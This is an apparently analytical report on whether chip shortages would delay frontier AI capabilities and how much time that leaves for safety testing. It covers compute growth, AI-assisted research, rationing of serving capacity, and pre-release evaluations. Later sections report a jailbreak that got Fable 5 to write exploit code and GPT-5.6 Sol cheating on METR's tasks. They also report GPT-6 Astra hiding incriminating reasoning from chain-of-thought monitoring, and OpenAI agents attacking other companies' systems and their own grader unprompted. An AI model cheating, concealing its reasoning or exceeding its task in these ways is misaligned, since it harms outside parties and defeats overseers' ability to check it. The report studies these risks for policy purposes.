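This test should use figures for individual developers, because the equations concern the compute of the company that builds the model. Worldwide chip sales also include chips used to recommend videos or serve other cloud customers. Sales growth has fallen since 2023, so a test based on sales would make the theory look less accurate than it is.

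| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103,000 H100-equivalents | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Anthropic | No estimate | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |

OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024, so its growth picked up a little. But OpenAI gave a smaller share of its compute to R&D in 2025 than in 2024, so its R&D compute grew more slowly than its total compute that year. In May, Epoch AI expected both companies' compute to grow about fourfold in 2026.

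Anthropic's growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the 2024 figure on Anthropic's reported cloud spending and the 2025 figure mostly on a leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Even the lowest estimate for 2024 and the highest for 2025 imply growth of only about 12-fold.

With the paper's values for ε and λ/β, 4.5-fold compute growth would produce a doubling time of 6.2 months, and 5.7-fold growth would produce a doubling time of 5.4 months. Faster compute growth may therefore explain part of the change, but it can't explain a doubling time of 3.6 months. Chinese developers are only about four months behind despite years of chip shortages, which also suggests that progress depends on more than compute, though they learn partly from American models.

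One possible explanation is that developers changed how they use their compute. Reinforcement learning trains a model by adjusting it according to whether it succeeds at tasks, and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If developers raised their scores by moving compute into reinforcement learning, the faster progress is temporary, because reinforcement learning's share of their compute can't keep rising. The doubling time would then lengthen again, even without a chip shortage.

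The other explanation matters more for judging delays. AI may now be doing enough of the research to speed it up.

### When AI does the research

In the second equation, only compute for experiments drives progress in algorithms. The main objection to the theory is that research also takes labour, which AI can now supply. If so, algorithms could improve faster even if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their results hold only while compute, rather than labour, limits research.

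The best evidence for the objection is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

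That estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80%, so outsiders can't check it.

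Anthropic's own data are consistent with this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must speed up the training code for a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

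In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, before a chip shortage could slow progress much.

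AI is still weak at parts of research that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic also says its models lag well behind people in choosing goals. These weaknesses limit how much labour AI can replace, whether or not chips are scarce.

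### Why experiments still need compute

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could advance, called this the strongest objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, though not a decisive one. Abundant AI labour could get more out of the same chips, for example by catching bugs before an experiment runs, stopping it once the answer is clear, or learning more from each result. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need few large experiments.

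METR's finding suggests that labour alone has a limited effect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double in pace. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12 times. Making researchers ten times as fast would therefore only double the pace of progress, in large part because compute for experiments is scarce.

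Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further and argues that compute caused much of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has more ideas to test and a strong reason to increase its R&D compute by the same factor. If it does, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, which cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

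This assumes the company can get more chips without paying much more for each one. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, reports that AI would keep its 80% share only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Chip rents rose only about 30% early in 2026, but a company that takes chips from paying customers gives up more than the rent. Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

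If a company's R&D compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, the company ends the year with half the compute it would otherwise have had. By the formula, its software progress with the same labour would be about 27% slower (0.5^0.45 is 0.73). After two such years, it would have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, and progress would be 46% slower.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But it studied a company whose compute had grown nearly sixfold in 2025 and whose compute spending was still growing fourfold a year, so the finding is weaker evidence against compute limits than it seems. Nobody has yet measured how slow compute growth affects AI-assisted research.

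Cheap experiments cannot fully replace experiments on full-scale models. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents used about $18,000 of compute to work on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### Whether AI research can run away from compute

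Suppose AI systems did all AI research, and a company could run more of them as its compute and algorithmic efficiency grew. Better algorithms would then let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Progress could accelerate without more compute if this feedback were strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

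In the second equation, a runaway happens if labour's share of the research input, multiplied by λ/β, is greater than one. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.67 for labour's share at OpenAI. With λ/β at 0.95, the product is 0.64, so there would be no runaway. The estimates are rough, though, and the calculation ignores that each new generation of AI may also do better research, which would strengthen the feedback. Davidson reported data on image recognition from the 2010s that put the feedback very slightly above the threshold. That result used research effort as a whole instead of labour alone.

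Below the threshold, the feedback still speeds up progress. With these values, it raises the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 0.95 to 2.6 doublings for every doubling of R&D compute. Fourfold compute growth would then produce a time-horizon doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly what METR now measures. The match is partly luck, since AI does not yet do all the research and the inputs are rough. But the calculation shows that AI could double the pace of progress and leave it just as dependent on compute, so halving compute growth would still halve the pace once research had adjusted.

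The length of the delay therefore depends on whether AI's contribution continues when compute growth slows. The next table applies each assumption to one-month tasks if compute growth falls now from fourfold to twofold.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Wait without a slowdown | Wait with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, or AI researchers whose numbers grow with compute | 9.5 months | 18.9 months | 9.5 months |
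| Compute and human staff | 9.5 months | 17.2 months | 7.7 months |
| AI labour that keeps up today's pace whatever happens to compute | 9.5 months | 11.0 months | 1.5 months |
| AI labour that doubles today's pace whatever happens to compute | 5.5 months | 5.9 months | Half a month |

In the last two rows, slower compute growth affects only the size of training runs. At fourfold growth, training compute contributes about 0.9 of the 3.3 doublings a year that METR now observes. Halving its growth removes only 0.45 of a doubling a year. In the last row, AI speeds up research so much that it can do one-month tasks earlier than it would on today's trend, despite the shortage.

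The last two rows are hard to believe for a shortage longer than a few months, because they require AI researchers to keep finding better methods with fewer chips to run on and test their ideas with than they would otherwise have. The first two rows are more plausible for a shortage that lasts for years. For a milestone less than a year away, the delay would be shorter than the 7.7 to 9.5 months in the first two rows, because a shortage takes time to slow research. If compute growth halves, a reasonable guess for the delay in reaching one-month tasks is a few months. A developer could shorten that delay by keeping chips for its researchers and giving fewer to its customers.

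## Working out what a shortage of serving capacity delays

When a developer keeps scarce chips for its researchers, it can't run the new model it has already built for everyone who wants it, so customers have to wait. How much risk this postpones depends on who can use the model in the meantime.

### Why a finished model can be scarce

Most software costs almost nothing to provide to one more customer, but an AI model uses computing time for every token (word fragment) it reads or writes. Heim told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee therefore loses money on its heaviest users.

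The same chips can train the next model, run experiments or serve customers. Training runs day and night, but customers mostly log on during working hours, so capacity is tightest then.

A developer could avoid shortages by ordering far more chips than it expects to need, but it has to commit before it knows the demand. Too many chips reduce its profits and too few send customers to competitors, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports Amodei's view that losing some customers for a while is better than going bankrupt by overestimating demand. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of cloud computing while its customers can leave at any time. A careful developer will therefore sometimes be short of serving capacity even when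 it could have ordered more.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce and how many tokens people might want. It considers a hypothetical case in which all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips, in 48,000 racks, provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

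The analysis divides each request into two stages. First the chips process the whole request at once, at a pace set by their arithmetic speed. Then they write the reply one token at a time, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast they can move data out of memory. They have to read about 500 gigabytes of model weights to write each token, but one read can produce a token for each of hundreds of users. On short requests, a rack's output therefore rises with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit and each extra user slows the others.

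The researchers then compared this theory with 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has nearly the same design, and so lowered their estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second. Longer requests reduce output a lot because the chips have to keep more text in memory for each user.

The last column below extends the estimates by one year, using the 3.4-fold yearly growth in supply that Epoch AI found.

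| Request | Input and output tokens | Output per second, end of 2025 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 68 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 20 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 1.7 billion |

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI based its growth rate on the number of tokens that Google and the whole industry process, both of which have been growing about tenfold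 a year.

If demand has kept growing at that rate since May, it is now between 0.7 billion and 14 billion tokens a second. The chips could still meet all of it if every request were the usual length for a coding agent. They would fall short on long agent sessions unless demand were near the bottom of its range.

Several assumptions could change this result. Epoch AI left out 60% of the world's computing power, but it also assumed that no chips were busy with research. These errors roughly cancel if about half of all compute goes to research, as at OpenAI. Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the leading American models. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that half of its price is profit, so it may need about four times as many chips per token. But people buy fewer tokens at a higher price. At Claude Opus 4.7's price, the $300 buys only about 5 million. With both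 corrections, supply still meets demand for ordinary agent requests but not for long sessions.

The growth rates are uncertain too. Umans AI's *The token gap*, a vendor's blog post, cites measurements of demand growth ranging from sevenfold to 30-fold a year and forecasts that demand will overtake supply between late 2026 and mid-2027. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold a year. Growth in tokens served also doesn't measure how many requests companies turned away.

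In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. Anthropic's list prices have not risen. In September, the company kept the base price of its Fable models the same and cut by 75% the charge for text a model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Heim said in the spring that developers preferred limiting use to raising prices, and usage limits are still the clearest sign of scarcity.

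A shortage at one company may also not show up in a world total. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the number operating worldwide. Its annualised revenue then rose from about $9 billion to over $30 billion in a few months. Anthropic admitted in April that this growth had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours.

### How companies ration

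Developers most often limit how much each customer can use. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes because Anthropic had begun counting peak-hour use more heavily. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI set daily limits on its cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription and added a $100-a-month plan.

Usage limits are easy to misread. In August Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase in weekly limits for its coding tool. But this replaced a temporary increase of 50%, so customers' limits fell by 17% (1.25 / 1.5 = 0.83). Anthropic acknowledged the reduction in its notice, which Reece (2026) quotes.

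A company short of compute can also close a product. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute, while use of its coding assistant was surging. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that the company passes up some opportunities for lack of compute, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Closing a video service can free compute for the company's most advanced language model, so this may speed up the spread of the riskier product.

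Companies can save chips less visibly by steering customers to smaller models. ChatGPT's automatic setting sends easy questions to a model that answers immediately, and Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default. Most customers still get an answer, but fewer use the strongest model.

The clearest case of a capacity limit on one model is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge for two weeks and would then have to pay by the token until Anthropic had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for a time. After access returned, Anthropic extended the free period more than once and blamed the phased launch on unexpectedly high demand, according to Sood's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access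 chaos once and for all* (2026).

A shortage at one developer does little to delay a capability if customers can buy it from another. In July, Anthropic dropped its plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and instead let customers on the expensive plans spend up to half of their usage limits on it. Customers on cheaper plans had to pay by the token. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with similar performance at a third of the cost.

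According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same arrangement was in place in early December, and free users still had no access. Capacity limits have therefore kept Anthropic's best public models from its free users for six months. The limits did not delay first public access, because anyone willing to pay by the token could use Fable 5 from its launch, except during the government's interruption.

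### Telling a capacity limit from a safety limit

A company may describe a lack of chips as caution because that sounds better to customers and investors. The form of the restriction often shows which is the real reason. A company short of chips limits the amount of use and sells more to those who pay more, whereas one worried about misuse limits particular abilities or admits only customers it has vetted, whatever others would pay. The first kind of limit ends when the company gets more chips, and the second when it has better safeguards or official approval.

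Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, saying that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It set up a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon Web Services, so that defenders could strengthen their code first (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argued the same day that Anthropic restricted access mainly because it lacked the hardware to run the model widely.

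The June release is some evidence against that explanation. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, the public form, has safeguards that send requests about some dangerous topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went only to vetted partners. Both forms need about the same amount of chip time per token, so a lack of chips cannot explain why Anthropic restricted only one of them. Later versions have followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's capabilities as the reason for restricting Mythos 5.

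The case of Mythos Preview is less clear. Fable 5, the later model, cost less than half as much per token, so it may also have been cheaper to run, and Anthropic may have had two reasons to wait. Pouladian could be right that Anthropic couldn't afford a wide release in April, even if it would have refused one anyway.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI began a phased release on 3 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. The first users were business customers of its cybersecurity platform, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that many paying subscribers were left waiting. In an interview transcribed by Owen (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier*, Altman said that safety and security work had delayed the model and that access to its cyber abilities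 would depend on the customer. The choice of first customers fits that explanation, but it doesn't show why ordinary subscribers had to wait for the model's other abilities. The reason could have been safety, capacity or a badly organised launch.

### How soon a capacity limit disappears

Suppose a developer has 1,000 racks for serving customers, never buys another, and uses them to run a coding agent the size of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's total for typical agent requests works out to 125,000 output tokens a second per rack, or 10.8 billion a day. If the racks are busy only half the time, because most customers work at similar hours, each produces 5.4 billion a day. At 1 million tokens a day per user, each rack serves 5,400 people, and all 1,000 serve 5.4 million.

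Now suppose that all 14 million software engineers who use AI daily want this agent. Demand is then 2.6 times capacity. The time until everyone can use it is:

months = 12 × log(2.6) / log(yearly growth in the number of users served)

That growth equals the gain in efficiency times the growth in chips, divided by the growth in tokens per user. The main case assumes that better methods triple each chip's output every year, which is a guess based on the pace of progress in training methods. The lower figure of 1.8 comes from dividing the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity by the 2.6-fold growth in raw compute.

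| Efficiency per year | Tokens per user per year | Chips | Time until the limit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Constant | Fixed | 10 months |
| 1.8-fold | Constant | Fixed | 19 months |
| 3-fold | Doubles | Fixed | 28 months |
| 3-fold | Triples | Fixed | Never |
| 3-fold | Constant | 2.5-fold a year | 6 months |

If each customer's use stays constant, the limit disappears within two years even if the developer buys no more chips. It can last much longer if people give agents longer tasks, because the extra use per person takes up the added capacity. The limit would also last longer for a model that needs four times as many chips per token, about 26 months in the main case.

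One contract can remove the limit much sooner. In the spring of 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, with access to come within a month. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool and ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX could spare the site because it had moved its own training to Colossus 2, Musk said in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The 1,000 racks in the example equal about 170,000 H100s, so renting a site the size of Colossus 1 would multiply capacity by 2.8 and end the shortage almost at once.

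Anthropic was rationing again within weeks, this time because of Fable 5. New models attract more customers and often need more chips per token, so whichever model is newest can be scarce for years on end, while each older one becomes plentiful. That delays wide use of any given capability by perhaps months or a year or two. A regulator could not rely on the delay, because a contract that nobody outside the companies knows about could end it within a month.

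### Use inside the company

A developer can run its best model for internal use on a small fraction of its chips. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, each using 25 million output tokens a day, the most that Apple's reported budget would buy at Kimi K2.6's price. They would need about 23 of the 1,000 racks in the example, or 2%. Ten times that use would still take less than a quarter of the racks.

Internal use was already heavy while outside access was narrow. In early June 2026, before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The figure covers all Claude models, so it doesn't show how much of the work Mythos did. Still, such heavy use shows that a developer has reason to give its own staff priority, since an hour of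 a scarce model's time may help finish the next model sooner instead of bringing in some revenue from a customer.

A shortage of serving capacity therefore does not delay the risks of internal deployment. It might even increase them if the company cuts the chips used for monitoring before it cuts those used for research.

A shortage of serving capacity can slow research when a company uses chips to serve customers instead of to train models. In July, after Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its expensive subscriptions, the programmer Willison (2026) wondered whether the company would have to cut back training to serve everyone. That would delay the next model and affect capabilities in the same way as slower compute growth. A company can give up other products first, as Sora's closure shows. It can also rent more chips, as Anthropic did, as long as another company has some to spare.

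### Theft and misuse need few chips

Someone who steals a model's weights has no customers to serve, so they need only enough chips to run one copy. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes and each GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so three chips could hold the model and a fourth would provide working memory. A model four times as large would need about a dozen chips. Export controls that apply above about 750 H100s would not stop a group that needs so few. One full rack could run about 3,500 agents at once, each writing 35 tokens a second, which is more agents than most criminal groups could use.

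Misuse through the developer's own service also needs little capacity. The usage limits on Fable 5 affect people who want to run it all day at a fixed price, but a criminal who wants help with one attack can pay by the token, at $50 per million output tokens. Rationing by price shuts out students and hobbyists before it shuts out a well-funded attacker. The safeguards that redirect dangerous requests are a better defence, and they work the same way regardless of chip supply.

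### The benefit of fewer users at first

Limited access can still reduce harm from faults that the developer missed. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of a million. If 1,000 people each start ten sessions a day, that happens about once every 100 days. If a million people do, it happens ten times a day. If the developer takes 100 days to notice and fix the fault in either case, there will be about one incident in the small group and about 1,000 in the large one.

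But a small group takes longer to reveal the fault. The developer needs about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the 1,000 people would take 300 days to run that many. A fault that appears once in a thousand sessions would show up on the first day. A small first group therefore helps the developer find common faults and limit the damage from rare ones, but it can't show that rare ones are absent.

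Who the first users are matters as much as how many there are. When price determines who gets access, many of them will be programmers and companies, whose work may never reveal how a model treats a teenager in distress. A developer that limits access for safety reasons can choose people who will look for the faults it fears most, as Anthropic did with security teams in Project Glasswing, but a capacity shortage does not select users this way.

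Users report some kinds of fault much more readily than others. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes redirected harmless requests, and expected fewer of these errors as testing continued after the launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers complain when a safeguard blocks honest work, but someone who finds a way past it to write malware will keep quiet, so the developer has to look for such bypasses itself.

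A capacity limit helps most with risks that grow with the number of users and that the developer is watching for. Even then, the developer would do better to plan a small first release, with chosen testers and a stated condition for widening it, than to let chip supply determine who gets access first and when the release widens.

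## Comparing the delay with the time risk assessment takes

Outside testers usually get a new model between a few days and four weeks before its release. They need more time after the developer finishes a model and before people start to use it. Slower compute growth, caused by a shortage of chips or power, might delay an important capability by a few months. Several rounds of testing could fit in that time, but the delay comes before there is a model to test.

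### How a developer tests a model

Developers report their tests in a system card, a long document that they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes roughly these stages:

1. Snapshots. The developer saves copies of the model during training and tests several of them, to see how its abilities are growing.
2. Automated tests. The model answers questions or carries out tasks that a program can score, for example on virology.
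3. Trials with people. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. In one, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.
4. Red-teaming. Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards.
5. Outside tests. Organisations such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do their own testing.
6. Decision. Anthropic's experts write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judges how the model changes the company's overall risk.

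Some of the assessment can start before the model is finished. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It expected the finished model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

Trials with people are hard to speed up. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans and estimated that producing them without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days. Graders have more to read as models help people produce more in a day.

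Building safeguards also takes time. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The filters still blocked many harmless requests at launch, because making them more precise would have delayed the release.

### How long outside testers get

Outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks to test a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Often they can only send the model prompts and read its answers. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in the tests and rerun them. That makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model doesn't have. But longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

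The table uses durations that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research for that list, with human spot checks.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
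| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks the code covers. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that reached that. The models in the table may not be typical, because many developers don't publish how long testers had. Testers also don't always work for the whole time they have access.

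A test also covers only the version the testers saw. OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but UK AISI could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A schedule therefore needs time for a second test after any fix.

### The government's 30 days

The 30 days in the June executive order are a maximum, and they come before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some accounts, including Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, describe them as 30 days before general release, but the public may get the model some weeks after the partners do.

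A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, just over the European minimum, so the full period would be long enough for a normal outside test. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and it creates no power to block a release.

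Outsiders can't check how much of the 30 days the agencies use. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House called its unpublished framework complete but did not say when companies would start using it. The next day, companies were in Washington to review what *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the current draft.

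Two OpenAI releases give some idea of the delays in practice. On 26 June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It made the model generally available 13 days later, on 9 July (Enterprise DNA, *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale for GPT-6 Astra, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI began releasing that model 27 days later. These are gaps between announcements, and the testing itself may have taken more or less time.

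### A model withdrawn after release

Governments can also act once a model is public. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

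The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those models could check this claim.

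Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the filter, the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The review, repair and retest took 18 days. If a one-week test before release found a similar fault, and these steps took as long, the whole process would take 25 days. That would leave five of the government's 30 days for any other problems.

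Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, because nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen. Withdrawal also stops honest users, so the decision needs care. Other agencies did not review the June order, and the official in charge of export controls said the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government also had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before it acted. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, recommends a permanent process that collects reports of new jailbreaks in one place, rates their severity and bases the response on that rating. Anthropic, Amazon and others have begun to draft a severity scale. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is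 to find.

### What people can do before the next model exists

People can write rules like these without waiting for a new model, so they can use the time a chip shortage gives them to do this and to build tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, got access to Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. If it had built them in the autumn, it might have had time to run them.

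More time with a finished model doesn't help if the tests are no longer good enough. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same setup. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither number. Another month with the same tasks would not have solved this, because METR needed better tasks, which it could work on between models.

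Testing current models can also help developers prepare for later ones. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April and used what it learned from testing it to plan safeguards for later models. Government testers also get better with practice. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that repeated testing let outside teams learn the company's systems and find more complex weaknesses than they could have found in a single evaluation.

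But preparation can't show what the next model will do, and some tests become less useful as models improve. Many safety checks rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A test that catches a behaviour in today's model may therefore miss the same behaviour in its successor.

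For risks inside the company, a test before public release may come too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff can use them. It then limits their use for an initial period before making them widely available as coding agents. A slower supply of chips doesn't delay internal use of a finished model, because the company can start using it immediately. Only a decision to wait delays it, whether the company makes that decision or a law requires it, as with the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

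### Amodei's case for using the time

In September 2026, Amodei argued that extra time had become useful. He wrote that AI models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down then to study those risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in complex ways, so researchers can learn from real failures.

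Amodei's main example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make models behave as intended.

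A chip shortage would probably not give him that much time. It might delay month-long tasks by a few months, and much of that delay would come after his six to 12 months have passed.

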